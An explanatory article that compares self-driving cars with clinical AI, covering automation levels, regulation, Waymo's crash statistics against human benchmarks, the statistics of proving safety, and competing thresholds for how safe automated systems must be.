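# AI in medicine and self-driving cars: what the vehicle safety debate teaches about deploying automated decision systems

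## What is being compared: self-driving cars and clinical AI

Self-driving cars and clinical AI are both automated decision systems, meaning software that makes decisions, or helps people make them, where a bad decision can injure someone. A self-driving car steers, brakes and navigates traffic. Clinical AI reads scans, suggests diagnoses or recommends treatments. Driverless cars now carry passengers in several American cities. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026), the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin reported that vehicles from Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, had covered more than 220 million miles by July 2026. Medicine has far less experience with software that acts alone, and for about a decade doctors and engineers have looked to self-driving cars for guidance on how to introduce it.

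### Levels of driving automation

Driver assistance software steers or brakes while a human driver watches the road and remains in charge. An automated driving system does all the driving within set conditions, and nobody in the driver's seat has to watch the road. Engineers classify both on a scale from SAE International, a vehicle engineering standards body.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels. At Level 0 the driver does everything, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency. At Level 1 software handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both, with the driver supervising throughout. From Level 3 upwards the software does all the driving while it is switched on. A Level 3 user may look away but must take over promptly when the system sounds an alert. A Level 4 system needs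 no such backup, because it can bring the car to a safe stop by itself. Level 4 systems may be limited to certain places or conditions, while a Level 5 system can drive anywhere an ordinary driver reasonably could. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, draws roughly the same line between Levels 3 and 4 by distinguishing between trips on which a person may have to drive to stay safe and trips on which a person may have to drive only to reach the destination.

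A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work, such as roads, areas, weather, speeds and times of day. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that runs only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. The domain matters at least as much as the level. Driverless airport shuttles have met the definition of Level 4 for decades, since barriers keep everything else off their fixed course, but a Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build.

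A level describes roles, not how well anyone performs them. The manufacturer assigns it according to the user's intended role in the design, and no set of tests can conclusively verify it. As SAE International points out, a driver who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. Likewise, someone who falls asleep at the wheel of a Level 3 car is still the person who is supposed to take over. A Level 2 system could be much better than a Level 4 one, and SAE International warns against reading the numbers as a ranking of merit or an order of deployment.

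### Assistive and autonomous clinical AI

Medicine usually divides clinical AI into just two categories, assistive and autonomous. Assistive AI advises a clinician, who makes the decision. The output of autonomous AI takes effect without a clinician first approving that case. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (Saenz, Harned and colleagues, 2023) illustrates both with X-rays. An assistive tool shows the radiologist the probability that an image contains an abnormality. An autonomous tool identifies the normal images and writes the reports on them, and the radiologist does not review those images.

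The European Union has approved ChestLink, a product of the second kind that reports on normal chest X-rays. In the United States, the best-known example is LumineticsCore, first sold as IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina from diabetes) in primary care clinics. According to the American Medical Association (AMA) in *Why health care AI can't replace medicine's human component*, it was the first AI that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared to make that diagnosis on the spot with no specialist reviewing it.

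Two categories leave out many systems that fall between them, and in 2020 Danielle Bitterman, Hugo Aerts and Raymond Mak proposed a graded scale modeled on the one for cars. *Defining autonomy in medical AI*, a Harvard program's short summary of the idea, calls it a "risk-based model". A system's place on the scale depends on who monitors and responds to medical events, who the backup decision-maker is, and how specific the software is to a medical field, health system and patient population. The close counterparts for cars are who monitors traffic, who takes over when something fails, and the operational design domain. Bitterman, Aerts and Mak thought a medical Level 5 unlikely in the near term, because every new field and population requires a new clinical evaluation.

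Some medical specialties have since developed their own scales. *Levels of Autonomous Radiology* (2022) starts from the SAE levels. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (2026) includes a "clinical operating domain", the counterpart of the "operational design domain" used for vehicles.

The same level number means different things in the two fields, though. SAE International leaves software that only informs or warns the driver out of its scheme, because such software does none of the driving. The X-ray tool that displays a probability would therefore be at Level 0 by the driving standard, like a blind-spot warning, whereas the dentistry framework puts comparable tools at Level 1. The difference is larger at Level 2, where a car is already steering itself and the driver has to notice a mistake and interrupt it. Level 2 dental software recommends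 a diagnosis or a plan, and nothing happens until the clinician approves. Both arrangements have a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve each decision or can override it, but interrupting an action already under way is a different task from approving one in advance.

Some medical definitions also assign legal liability, which the driving scale does not. SAE International describes its roles as technical and not legal, so calling a car Level 4 does not determine who pays after a crash. *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, by Abramoff, Tobey and Char, defines an autonomous system as one that makes clinical decisions without human oversight and whose creator assumes medical liability. Michael Abramoff founded the company behind IDx-DR, so this is partly a commitment by a manufacturer. Under that definition, software that acts alone would not count as autonomous if its maker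 disclaimed responsibility, so it is safer to compare medicine with driving by the plainer test of whether a clinician approves the case first.

### Who gives permission

In the United States, the federal government mostly regulates products, such as cars and medical devices, and the states regulate the people who use them, such as drivers and clinicians. Software that replaces the driver or clinician does not fit this division, because it is a product that does the person's job.

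No federal agency approves the safety of a car model before it goes on sale. Carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which deal largely with equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. Once a model is on sale, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates defects and can order a recall. For software, a recall can mean just an update. Slotkin reports that in June 2026 Waymo recalled the software on all its vehicles after several entered stretches of highway closed for construction.

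States license drivers, and some have extended that power to automated driving. In California, a company needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test and deploy driverless cars, and further permission from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. San Francisco's police and fire departments objected when the state loosened its restrictions on Waymo and on Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, in 2023, according to The Health Care Blog. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits within months.

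The main federal check comes earlier in medicine than it does for cars. The FDA reviews medical devices before sale, except for most of the lowest-risk ones, and software that diagnoses disease generally counts as a device. Congress has exempted some software that only advises clinicians, provided they can examine the basis for the advice themselves. Whether the FDA reviews a product can therefore depend on whether there is a human in the loop.

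State medical boards, not the FDA, issue licenses to treat patients, and they issue them only to people. A company whose software prescribes drugs without a doctor may therefore need a state's consent as well as the FDA's. Utah's prescribing pilots are an early attempt to provide that state consent.

Operators of driverless cars collect much of their safety evidence on public roads, under permits that a state can withdraw, while makers of diagnostic devices usually have to bring evidence to the FDA before the first sale. Recommending that medicine copy the car industry therefore means, in part, recommending that some of the evidence come after deployment begins.

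### How the comparison developed

Writers on health care took up the comparison while driverless cars were still experimental. *Self-driving cars are almost here, aren't they?*, a 2016 essay on the health policy blog The Incidental Economist, began with the hope that progress in driverless cars meant progress in medicine, but ended up doubting both. Google's cars had driven 1.7 million miles without a death, which showed very little because human drivers would have caused only about 0.02 deaths over that distance, at the rate the essay gave of 1.08 per 100 million miles. The essay predicted that measurement would be even harder in medicine, because many procedures that software might take over are rare compared with miles driven and much medical error goes unreported.

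A year later Eran Rubens, a technology executive at Philips Healthcare, tried to apply the levels to clinical AI in *Self-driving doctors?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Rubens compared a car's permitted driving conditions to types of exam and patient condition, and the driver's supervision to the clinician's review. Rubens also worried that a few good experiences can persuade people to trust a system beyond its limits, and the driver in a fatal Tesla crash had ignored prompts to keep hands on the wheel.

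The physician Nirav Shah was more skeptical about the near term. Stanford Medicine's *AI will not solve health care challenges now* reports his comparison of AI in primary care to a self-driving car stuck in a New Delhi traffic jam. Shah and Justin Norden then developed the comparison in the NEJM Catalyst article *What AI in Health Care Can Learn from the Long Road*. They observed that years of work had not produced fully autonomous cars, and advised medicine to begin with software that supports physicians' decisions. They also argued that full replacement might suit vehicles, but that health care should prefer augmentation. The argument from slow progress has weakened now that Level 4 cars carry passengers every day, though Level 5 remains out of reach. The case for augmentation rests on a view about what patients need from doctors, so it has to be defended on that ground, regardless of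 how well the cars perform.

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, argues that medical AI must earn the public's trust before it takes on diagnosis. He makes the case in the book *A Giant Leap* and in an interview, KevinMD's *Gradually, then suddenly* (2026). He expects that at some point medical AI will make a mistake that kills someone. If the public has little confidence in it by then, a single case could set the field back five years, and doctors and nurses who fear for their jobs would have good reason to publicize it. He would therefore start with work where errors do little harm, such as drafting visit notes and summarizing charts. He points to Waymo as the model for this gradual approach. Cruise control came first, then automatic braking, then millions of miles with a driver watching, and only then cars with no driver.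 His cautionary example is Cruise, which went out of business after one of its cars ran over a woman.

This history conflates drivers' comfort with automation and evidence that a car can drive itself. Cruise control and automatic braking made drivers comfortable with machines but produced no such evidence. The supervised miles did, because the software being tested was the software that would later drive alone. (SAE International classes a Level 4 prototype as Level 4 even with a test driver on board.) The medical equivalent of those miles would be an autonomous diagnostic system working under close review. An AI scribe that writes excellent notes may earn goodwill, as Wachter hopes, but its record doesn't show whether a different system can be trusted to assess patients with chest pain.

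Others see the same cars as a reason to adopt clinical AI faster. Wachter expects physicians working with AI to provide the best care, and AI alone to be medicine's "economy class". In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla disputed this in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in the medical journal JAMA. They forecast that superior autonomous AI would be ready for some cognitive medical tasks by 2030. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, answered that for now "physicians have to be in the loop", according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026).

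Emanuel and Baker-Butler then turned the analogy against Wachter, in a reply that Wachter published in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026). They wrote that keeping a physician in the loop is like letting people continue to drive cars with automatic safety features, which they said kill 70% more people than Waymo would. The analogy holds only if autonomous medical AI already has an advantage like Waymo's. The studies they cite in the reply favor the AI, but they measured the quality of its history-taking with patient actors and of its treatment recommendations in 461 real visits, not the number of patients harmed.

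### Two measures, and what an analogy has to show

Wachter's summary of Cruise leaves out a detail that changes the lesson. A hit-and-run driver had thrown the woman into the Cruise car's path, and according to Slotkin, the company was not to blame for the first impact. The car then dragged her about 20 feet, and Cruise's report to federal regulators omitted the dragging. So the company got into trouble for its incomplete report as well as for what its car did.

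The debate about vehicle safety uses two measures, accident rate and accountability. The accident rate is the number of harmful events divided by exposure, such as crashes per million miles or injuries per thousand prescriptions. Accountability is the duty of an identified party to explain what a system did, correct it and accept sanctions. Doing well on one measure does not guarantee doing well on the other. A company with a low accident rate may conceal its crashes, and a surgeon who answers fully for every error may still make more of them than a machine would.

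Any argument that applies a lesson from self-driving cars to clinical AI assumes that a practice worked or failed on the road because of features that driving shares with medicine, and concludes that it will probably do the same in medicine. Other similarities add little, however many there are. A single difference is enough to defeat the argument if it removes whatever made the practice work. For example, supervised driving protected the public because a test driver could see a mistake coming and brake. If a wrong diagnosis comes to light only months later, a doctor who watches the software just as closely may have nothing to react to.

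## Accident rates: how to show that a machine is safer than people

An accident rate is weak evidence of safety without a comparison, such as the rate for human drivers on the same streets. Researchers must choose which events and whose miles to count, and which humans to compare against, and each choice can change the result. Crash injuries are fairly easy to count because they usually show at once and the police record many of them, but harm from a wrong diagnosis is much harder to count.

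A crash rate can be based on crashes or on crashed vehicles, and it is easy to confuse the two. In an example from Waymo, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the 3.3. Compared with the 1.9, a fleet of average safety would look nearly 80% worse than average.

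### How many miles without a death

In the 2016 paper *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. They began with the easiest case, a fleet that kills no one during the test.

Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of getting through a mile without one is 1 − F, and the chance of getting through n miles is (1 − F) multiplied by itself n times. Suppose the cars were only as safe as people. A long enough run without a death would then be very unlikely, so a fleet that achieves one is probably safer than that. To claim this with confidence C, the chance of such a run at the human death rate must be no more than 1 − C:

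(1 − F)^n = 1 − C

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F when F is tiny, gives the number of miles:

n = −ln(1 − C) / F

At 95% confidence the numerator is about 3.0. The human rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and dividing 3.0 by that rate gives 275 million miles that the fleet must drive without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The 95% means that a fleet no safer than human drivers would pass the test at most one time in twenty, not that a fleet that passes is 95% likely to be safer.

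The same formula can be used to estimate the highest plausible rate from the miles already driven. After n miles with no harmful event, the upper confidence bound on the rate is about 3/n, and any higher rate is hard to reconcile with the record. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles without a death by 2015, according to Kalra and Paddock, so their death rate could still have been about 210 times that of human drivers. The formula also applies to medicine. After 300 prescriptions without an injury, the true injury rate could still be 1 in 100.

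The minimum of 275 million miles applies only if nobody dies during the test. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two deaths raise it to about 580 million. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that a fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles to show that it was 20% safer than people, with an 80% chance that the test would detect the difference. For a 5% improvement, the figure was 215 billion miles, which they called "almost ludicrous". Large improvements are far easier to detect because the required mileage depends on the square of the gap between the two rates. By their formula, a car that halved the death rate would need roughly 1.1 billion miles.

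Comparing rates of more common harms takes much less driving, because the precision of the estimate depends on the number of events. Reported injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show with 95% confidence that a car's injury rate is no higher than the human rate. Waymo was already relying on more common events when it had driven 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), that distance was enough to detect moderate-to-large differences in minor collisions. However, a car that is good at avoiding minor collisions is not necessarily as good at avoiding deaths.

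Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release, and called for other evidence such as simulation. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, objects that their calculation uses no information about a car except its mileage. Any company developing a car would take precautions that give some confidence in it before test driving begins, so it is better to ask how much the miles add to that confidence.

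*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the shortage of crash data by simulating ordinary traffic with dangerous encounters made far more frequent than they are in reality. The method gives each simulated crash correspondingly less weight, so that the final rate still describes normal traffic. The accuracy of that rate is limited by how realistic the simulated drivers are, but a regulator could have it before the cars were deployed on a large scale.

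### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death (55 fewer) and 82% fewer causing any injury (841 fewer).

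If 55 fewer serious crashes is a 94.8% reduction, human drivers would have had about 58, and Waymo had 3.

Three is a small count, and by chance it might have been one or six. Statisticians usually model such counts with the Poisson distribution, which applies to rare events that happen independently. If the long-run average is m, the probability of seeing exactly k events is e^(−m) × m^k / k!. With k = 0 this is e^(−m), which gives the zero-event formula. For an observed count of 3, the 95% interval for m runs from 0.6 to 8.8. If m were above 8.8, a count of 3 or fewer would occur less than 2.5% of the time, and if m were below 0.6, a count of 3 or more would be just as unlikely. Compared with the expected 58, this is a reduction of between 85% and 99%.

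| Crash outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

These intervals don't include the uncertainty in the human rate. But even at the unfavorable end of the interval, the difference would disappear only if the benchmark for serious crashes were more than six times too high. Luck is not a plausible explanation for a gap this large, so if the result is wrong, the comparison itself must be flawed.

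The improvement varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. They had 7 with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. Rear-end crashes fell much less, to 88 from an expected 169, and make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes. In most of them, the other driver probably failed to stop. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined federal crash reports from every American operator of automated driving systems. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times they were hit from behind, compared with a one-to-one ratio for human drivers.

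### Deaths

There is much less evidence on deaths. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, 271 million miles of human driving would produce about three deaths, so even a fleet that had killed nobody over that distance would fall just short of their threshold. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, reported that Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, though they were not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out to Zipper that this is a higher death rate than the American average of about one per 80 million miles.

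Raifman's division is correct, but two events can't support much of a conclusion. The 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 7.2 events, so Waymo's true rate could have been anywhere from about a sixth of the national average to four and a half times it. The comparison also has the units problem described above. When a two-car collision kills someone, the national statistics divide that death by the miles of both cars, while Raifman divides it by Waymo's miles alone.

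Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes because, it says, it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. Its count of serious crashes includes fatal ones, so the record to June 2026 can contain at most three fatal crashes. If there were two, the upper confidence bound on the fatal crash rate would be about 2.3 per 100 million miles, roughly double the national death rate.

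A 95% fall in serious crashes is weaker evidence of a fall in deaths than it looks. If both of the fatal crashes that Zipper reported are among Waymo's three, nearly all of the measured reduction is in injuries that people survive. Waymo offers indirect evidence from simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's Mcity research center and led the simulation work described above, suggested to Zipper that robotaxi crashes could be deadlier because passengers often don't wear seat belts. Nobody has yet shown that Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers, though the indirect evidence leans that way.

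Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, estimates that a clear comparison with human drivers will take about 2 billion miles. Waymo had driven 170.7 million by December 2025 and added about 100 million in the next six months. At that pace it would reach 2 billion in 2035, or sooner if the fleet keeps growing.

### How the human benchmark is built

Waymo's rate of injury crashes varies little between cities, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The human benchmark varies far more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's rate is 90% below the benchmark in San Francisco and 65% below it in Los Angeles. Much of the variation in this advantage comes from the benchmark rather than the cars, so it matters how Waymo's researchers calculate the benchmark.

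The method comes from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study of Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles. The researchers started with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the areas where Waymo operates. They kept only passenger vehicles and left out freeways, where Waymo had hardly driven. Robotaxis follow customer demand, which tends to take them to dense neighborhoods with more crashes, so the researchers weighted each neighborhood's human crash rate by Waymo's mileage there.

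The next correction is for crashes that people never report. Robotaxi companies have had to report even trivial contact to NHTSA, whereas NHTSA estimates that drivers fail to report 32% of injury crashes and 60% of those that only damage property. Kusano and colleagues therefore multiplied the human injury crash rate by nearly one and a half to account for the missing 32%. This adjustment is large and relies on a national estimate, though underreporting probably differs from city to city. Without it, the expected number of injury crashes to June 2026 would fall from 1,024 to about 700, and Waymo's advantage from 82% to 74%. The serious-injury and airbag comparisons don't use the correction, which probably understates Waymo's advantage, since people are likely to leave some of those crashes unreported too.

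Kusano and colleagues also counted every crash regardless of fault. This means the company doesn't have to judge its own blame, and the count includes harm that a fault-based count could miss. If a robotaxi brakes abruptly for no good reason and the car behind runs into it, the driver behind may well be legally at fault, but the crash still goes into Waymo's total.

Police records do not list vehicles that made no contact in a crash. To match them, Waymo leaves out crashes in which its own car touched nothing. The comparison would therefore still miss a crash in which a stalled robotaxi caused two other cars to swerve into each other.

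The available data do not capture some differences. Crash rates are higher late at night, for instance, but the official mileage figures are annual averages that do not separate night from day. None of the cities gets much snow. The comparison covers only surface streets, so it provides almost no evidence about the freeway driving that California banned Waymo from in November 2026.

The results have been stable as the cars have driven more miles. After 56.7 million miles, injury crashes at intersections were 96% below the benchmark, according to a summary by Human Progress, a website that collects evidence of progress. They were still 96% below it in June 2026, after nearly five times that distance.

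### Who does the counting

Almost all the evidence so far comes from Waymo, which has an interest in showing that its cars are safe. In January 2026 Liu told Zipper that no unbiased, transparent analysis of the cars' safety had yet appeared. Waymo replied that it publishes its crash and location data for anyone to check.

In July, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) published *Rise of the machines*, an independent analysis for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. They accounted for unreported crashes by screening the self-driving cars' incidents rather than inflating the human figures. They read the descriptions of 977 incidents that operators had reported to NHTSA between 2021 and 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each one. They excluded incidents that were off public roads, were not really crashes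 or happened under manual control. Only 22% of the rest met or might have met the test. Two of the three researchers had to agree on each case, and all three discussed disputed cases.

For driverless Waymos, this left 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Collision Repair Mag gives the human total as 900,509 crashes in about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

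IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* shows that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is meaningless because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, and human drivers would have had roughly two crashes over that distance. The San Francisco difference is probably smaller partly because Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with drivers across the wider urban area, without the adjustment for busy neighborhoods. They also counted all police-reportable crashes, and Waymo's advantage is larger for crashes with injuries. In the four cities together, Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure of 82%.

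Independent researchers have now done the analysis, but they still depend on the companies for data. Waymo supplies the mileage, and the operators write the crash descriptions. Jang found that in 18% of crashes where an airbag had gone off, the operator's description omitted the airbag and made the crash seem too minor to report. The airbag was still recorded in a separate field on the form, which both Waymo's count and the IIHS study use.

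Unreported crashes would overturn the result for serious injuries only if Waymo were hiding about 50 of them. That would be difficult, since Cruise could not conceal even one crash for long, and each of these would involve a badly hurt person, probably a police report, and a regulator with the power to investigate.

### Software that keeps changing

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that Waymo constantly changes its software and vehicles, so today's car may differ from the one that drove many of the recorded miles. The statistics treat a mile in 2022 as carrying the same risk as a mile in 2026. Koopman would have companies "reset the odometer" after each major update.

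Waymo pools all its miles because smaller samples give weaker results, but it now drives enough that a single quarter also provides evidence. Waymo (2026) had already published the same comparison for the period to March 2026, when the totals were 47 fewer serious crashes and 707 fewer injury crashes. Subtracting those from the June totals gives the figures for April to June, when Waymo drove roughly 50 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have had about 8 serious crashes and 160 injury crashes. Waymo appears to have had no serious crashes and about 30 injury crashes.

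The recent software had no serious crashes, against an expected 8. The upper bound for zero events is 3.0, so its serious crash rate was at least 60% lower than expected. Injury crashes were again about 80% lower. These figures are rough because both sets of totals are rounded and Waymo doesn't count a crash as serious until it obtains the police report. Still, they answer the concern that good results from older miles hide worse performance by the recent software.

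Crash rates can't resolve Koopman's further worry that the next update might be dangerous, because they only cover versions that have already been on the road. In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall because its cars were driving past stopped school buses, and Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics center at George Mason University, suggested that a faulty update could be the cause. Confidence in a new version has to come from testing before release, and Waymo itself treats the safety of past versions and the safety of the next one as separate questions.

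### Careful drivers, empty cars and extra miles

The human benchmark is an average that includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so beating it is less impressive than beating a sober driver who is paying attention. Waymo agrees that a comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be valuable, but says their crash rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

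A rough comparison with unimpaired drivers is still possible. Kalra and Paddock reported that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. If the same shares applied to serious crashes, with no overlap, removing all of those crashes from the benchmark but keeping the impaired drivers' miles would reduce the expected number from 58 to 27. Waymo's 3 would still be 89% lower, even though keeping those miles makes the comparison harsher on Waymo than a proper calculation would be. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, also found that Waymo's claims for bodily injury were 92% lower than for drivers in general and 90% lower than for drivers of recent models, which have better safety equipment. Waymo would probably meet the standard of a careful driver on injuries, though whether that is the right standard is a separate question.

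A subtler problem is that a robotaxi has no driver to injure and often no passenger either. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an unoccupied car. Among crashes of comparable seriousness, someone was hurt in 28% of those with a driverless car and 66% of those with a human driver. Counting only driverless cars with passengers raised the 28% to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

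This reduces Waymo's advantage on injuries. If its 183 injury crashes rose in the same proportion, there would be about 285, or 72% fewer than human drivers would have had. This estimate is rough because trips with passengers may differ from empty trips in route and time of day. But empty seats can't explain why Waymo injured so few pedestrians, or why airbags went off so much less often, because a Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

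Total crashes can also rise when the rate per mile falls, if people drive more. In Zipper's example, a car is 20% safer but leads to 30% more driving, so crashes rise by 4%. They rise because the safety gain is so small. If all driving moved to cars with an injury rate 82% lower, mileage would have to grow more than fivefold before injuries increased.

### Other companies' cars

None of this carries over to another company's cars, which have different software, sensors and operating rules. Even industry-wide statistics can mislead. Jang found that one common method of identifying driverless crashes in the federal data for 2021 to 2024 selected 456 incidents, 455 of them Waymo's.

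Little is known about the safety of the other operators, as Tesla's case shows. In July 2026 the company said that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without human supervision and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). If "notable" means an injury crash, the zero-event formula gives an upper bound of about 7.9 injury crashes per million miles, more than twice the human benchmark of 3.25 that Waymo uses for Austin. A fleet as safe as human drivers would drive that distance without an injury crash nearly 30% of the time. Tesla's statement was therefore compatible with a very safe car or one considerably less safe than a human driver.

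Later crash reports are just as hard to interpret. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes eight crashes in the first two months of service for the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, only four of them happened in driverless service, all at about 5 miles per hour or less. The two crashes with reported injuries happened during tests at higher speeds with a driver on board. Comparing all eight with Waymo's injury crashes would mix test drives with passenger service, and minor bumps with crashes that injured people.

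*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a commentary on NHTSA's latest data, argues that Tesla's robotaxi crashes are increasing faster than its robotaxi miles. The article also covers Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the driver-assistance software in Tesla owners' own cars. Tesla claims that cars using this software have far fewer major collisions than human drivers do, but a person is still watching the road, so the record can't show how the cars perform unsupervised.

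NHTSA (2026) estimated in October that Tesla had about 1,000 robotaxis, enough to build a meaningful injury record fairly quickly. Outsiders can use that record only if Tesla discloses its mileage. Companies must report their crashes to NHTSA, but as Teoh and colleagues point out, no national rule requires them to report their miles, and Waymo's rivals publish few mileage figures or none.

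## How safe is safe enough

Even when a machine's accident rate is known, someone has to decide whether it is low enough to permit the machine. Proposed standards range from slightly safer than an average driver to a hundred times safer.

### Four thresholds and a hypothetical fleet

The lowest bar is the average driver. A car clears it by having fewer harmful crashes per mile than people do, impaired drivers included.

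Requiring a net reduction in harm differs from requiring a lower rate of harm because the total also matters. Extra driving therefore counts against the car, as do trips that its passengers would otherwise have made by bus. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by Germany's transport minister, adopted a threshold of this kind. It concluded that a state may license automated driving only if the technology is expected to cause less harm than human driving, which it called "a positive balance of risks".

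Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles with two aims. Authorized vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and the roads should be safer with them than without them.

The most demanding thresholds require self-driving cars to be many times safer than human drivers. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) used a survey in China to estimate that the public would tolerate self-driving cars if they were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Others want the cars to be nearly perfect.

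A hypothetical self-driving fleet kills 50 people on roads where average drivers would have killed 100. Ten of the 50 die because the software sometimes fails to recognize a person lying in the road, a mistake a careful driver would not have made.

According to Kalra and Paddock's figures, impairment and distraction play a part in about half of fatal crashes, so careful drivers would also have killed roughly 50 people.

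| Threshold | Deaths allowed, where average drivers would cause 100 | The fleet that causes 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the average driver | Under 100 | Passes |
| Net reduction in harm | Under 100, including deaths from any extra driving | Passes unless mileage doubles |
| Careful and competent driver | About 50 | Borderline |
| Four to five times as safe | 20–25 | Fails |
| 90% safer | 10 | Fails |

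The fleet kills ten people who would have survived if careful humans had been driving, but it also prevents about ten deaths that those drivers would have caused, perhaps because it reacts faster. Whether it meets the British standard depends on whether officials count deaths or judge how well it drives.

The British government has proposed to judge automated vehicles by how they drive. In June 2026 the Department for Transport published ten draft principles for consultation in *Automated vehicles* (2026). Most of them describe behavior, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and staying within the system's limits. The department decided against a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage reduction in collisions. British trials are too small to prove that a car has met such a target, local crash records are unreliable, and collision statistics arrive too late for officials who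 must decide before the cars are deployed. Regulators elsewhere are also defining a careful driver by skill. The Dutch vehicle authority defines one as someone good enough to enter the training program for driving examiners.

Under the draft, the hypothetical fleet would probably fail because it does not reliably detect a hazard that any attentive person would see. The department expects that cars which behave like careful drivers will also be as safe as careful drivers. That is plausible, but the fleet shows that cars can be that safe without behaving like careful drivers, and a car could also pass every behavioral test and then crash in situations that nobody had thought to test. It makes sense to examine behavior before deployment, when there is little other evidence, but once a fleet has driven enough miles, its record should count for more. The Act requires the government to assess the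 fleet's performance every year.

Under the draft, companies should also base their comparisons on British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. Waymo's published benchmark is an average of all drivers in American cities, so it would not meet this requirement, however much safer Waymo's cars are than that average.

The ten avoidable deaths raise another objection, that the fleet saves some people by killing others. The German commission prohibits "offsetting" victims in an unavoidable crash, so no one may program a car to sacrifice one person to save several. But it treats a general reduction of risk differently, comparing it to vaccination. A vaccine harms a few people, but nobody knows beforehand who they will be, so vaccination is in everyone's interest. The commission accepts that programming cars to minimize casualties could be justified on the same ground, provided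 this reduces every road user's risk equally.

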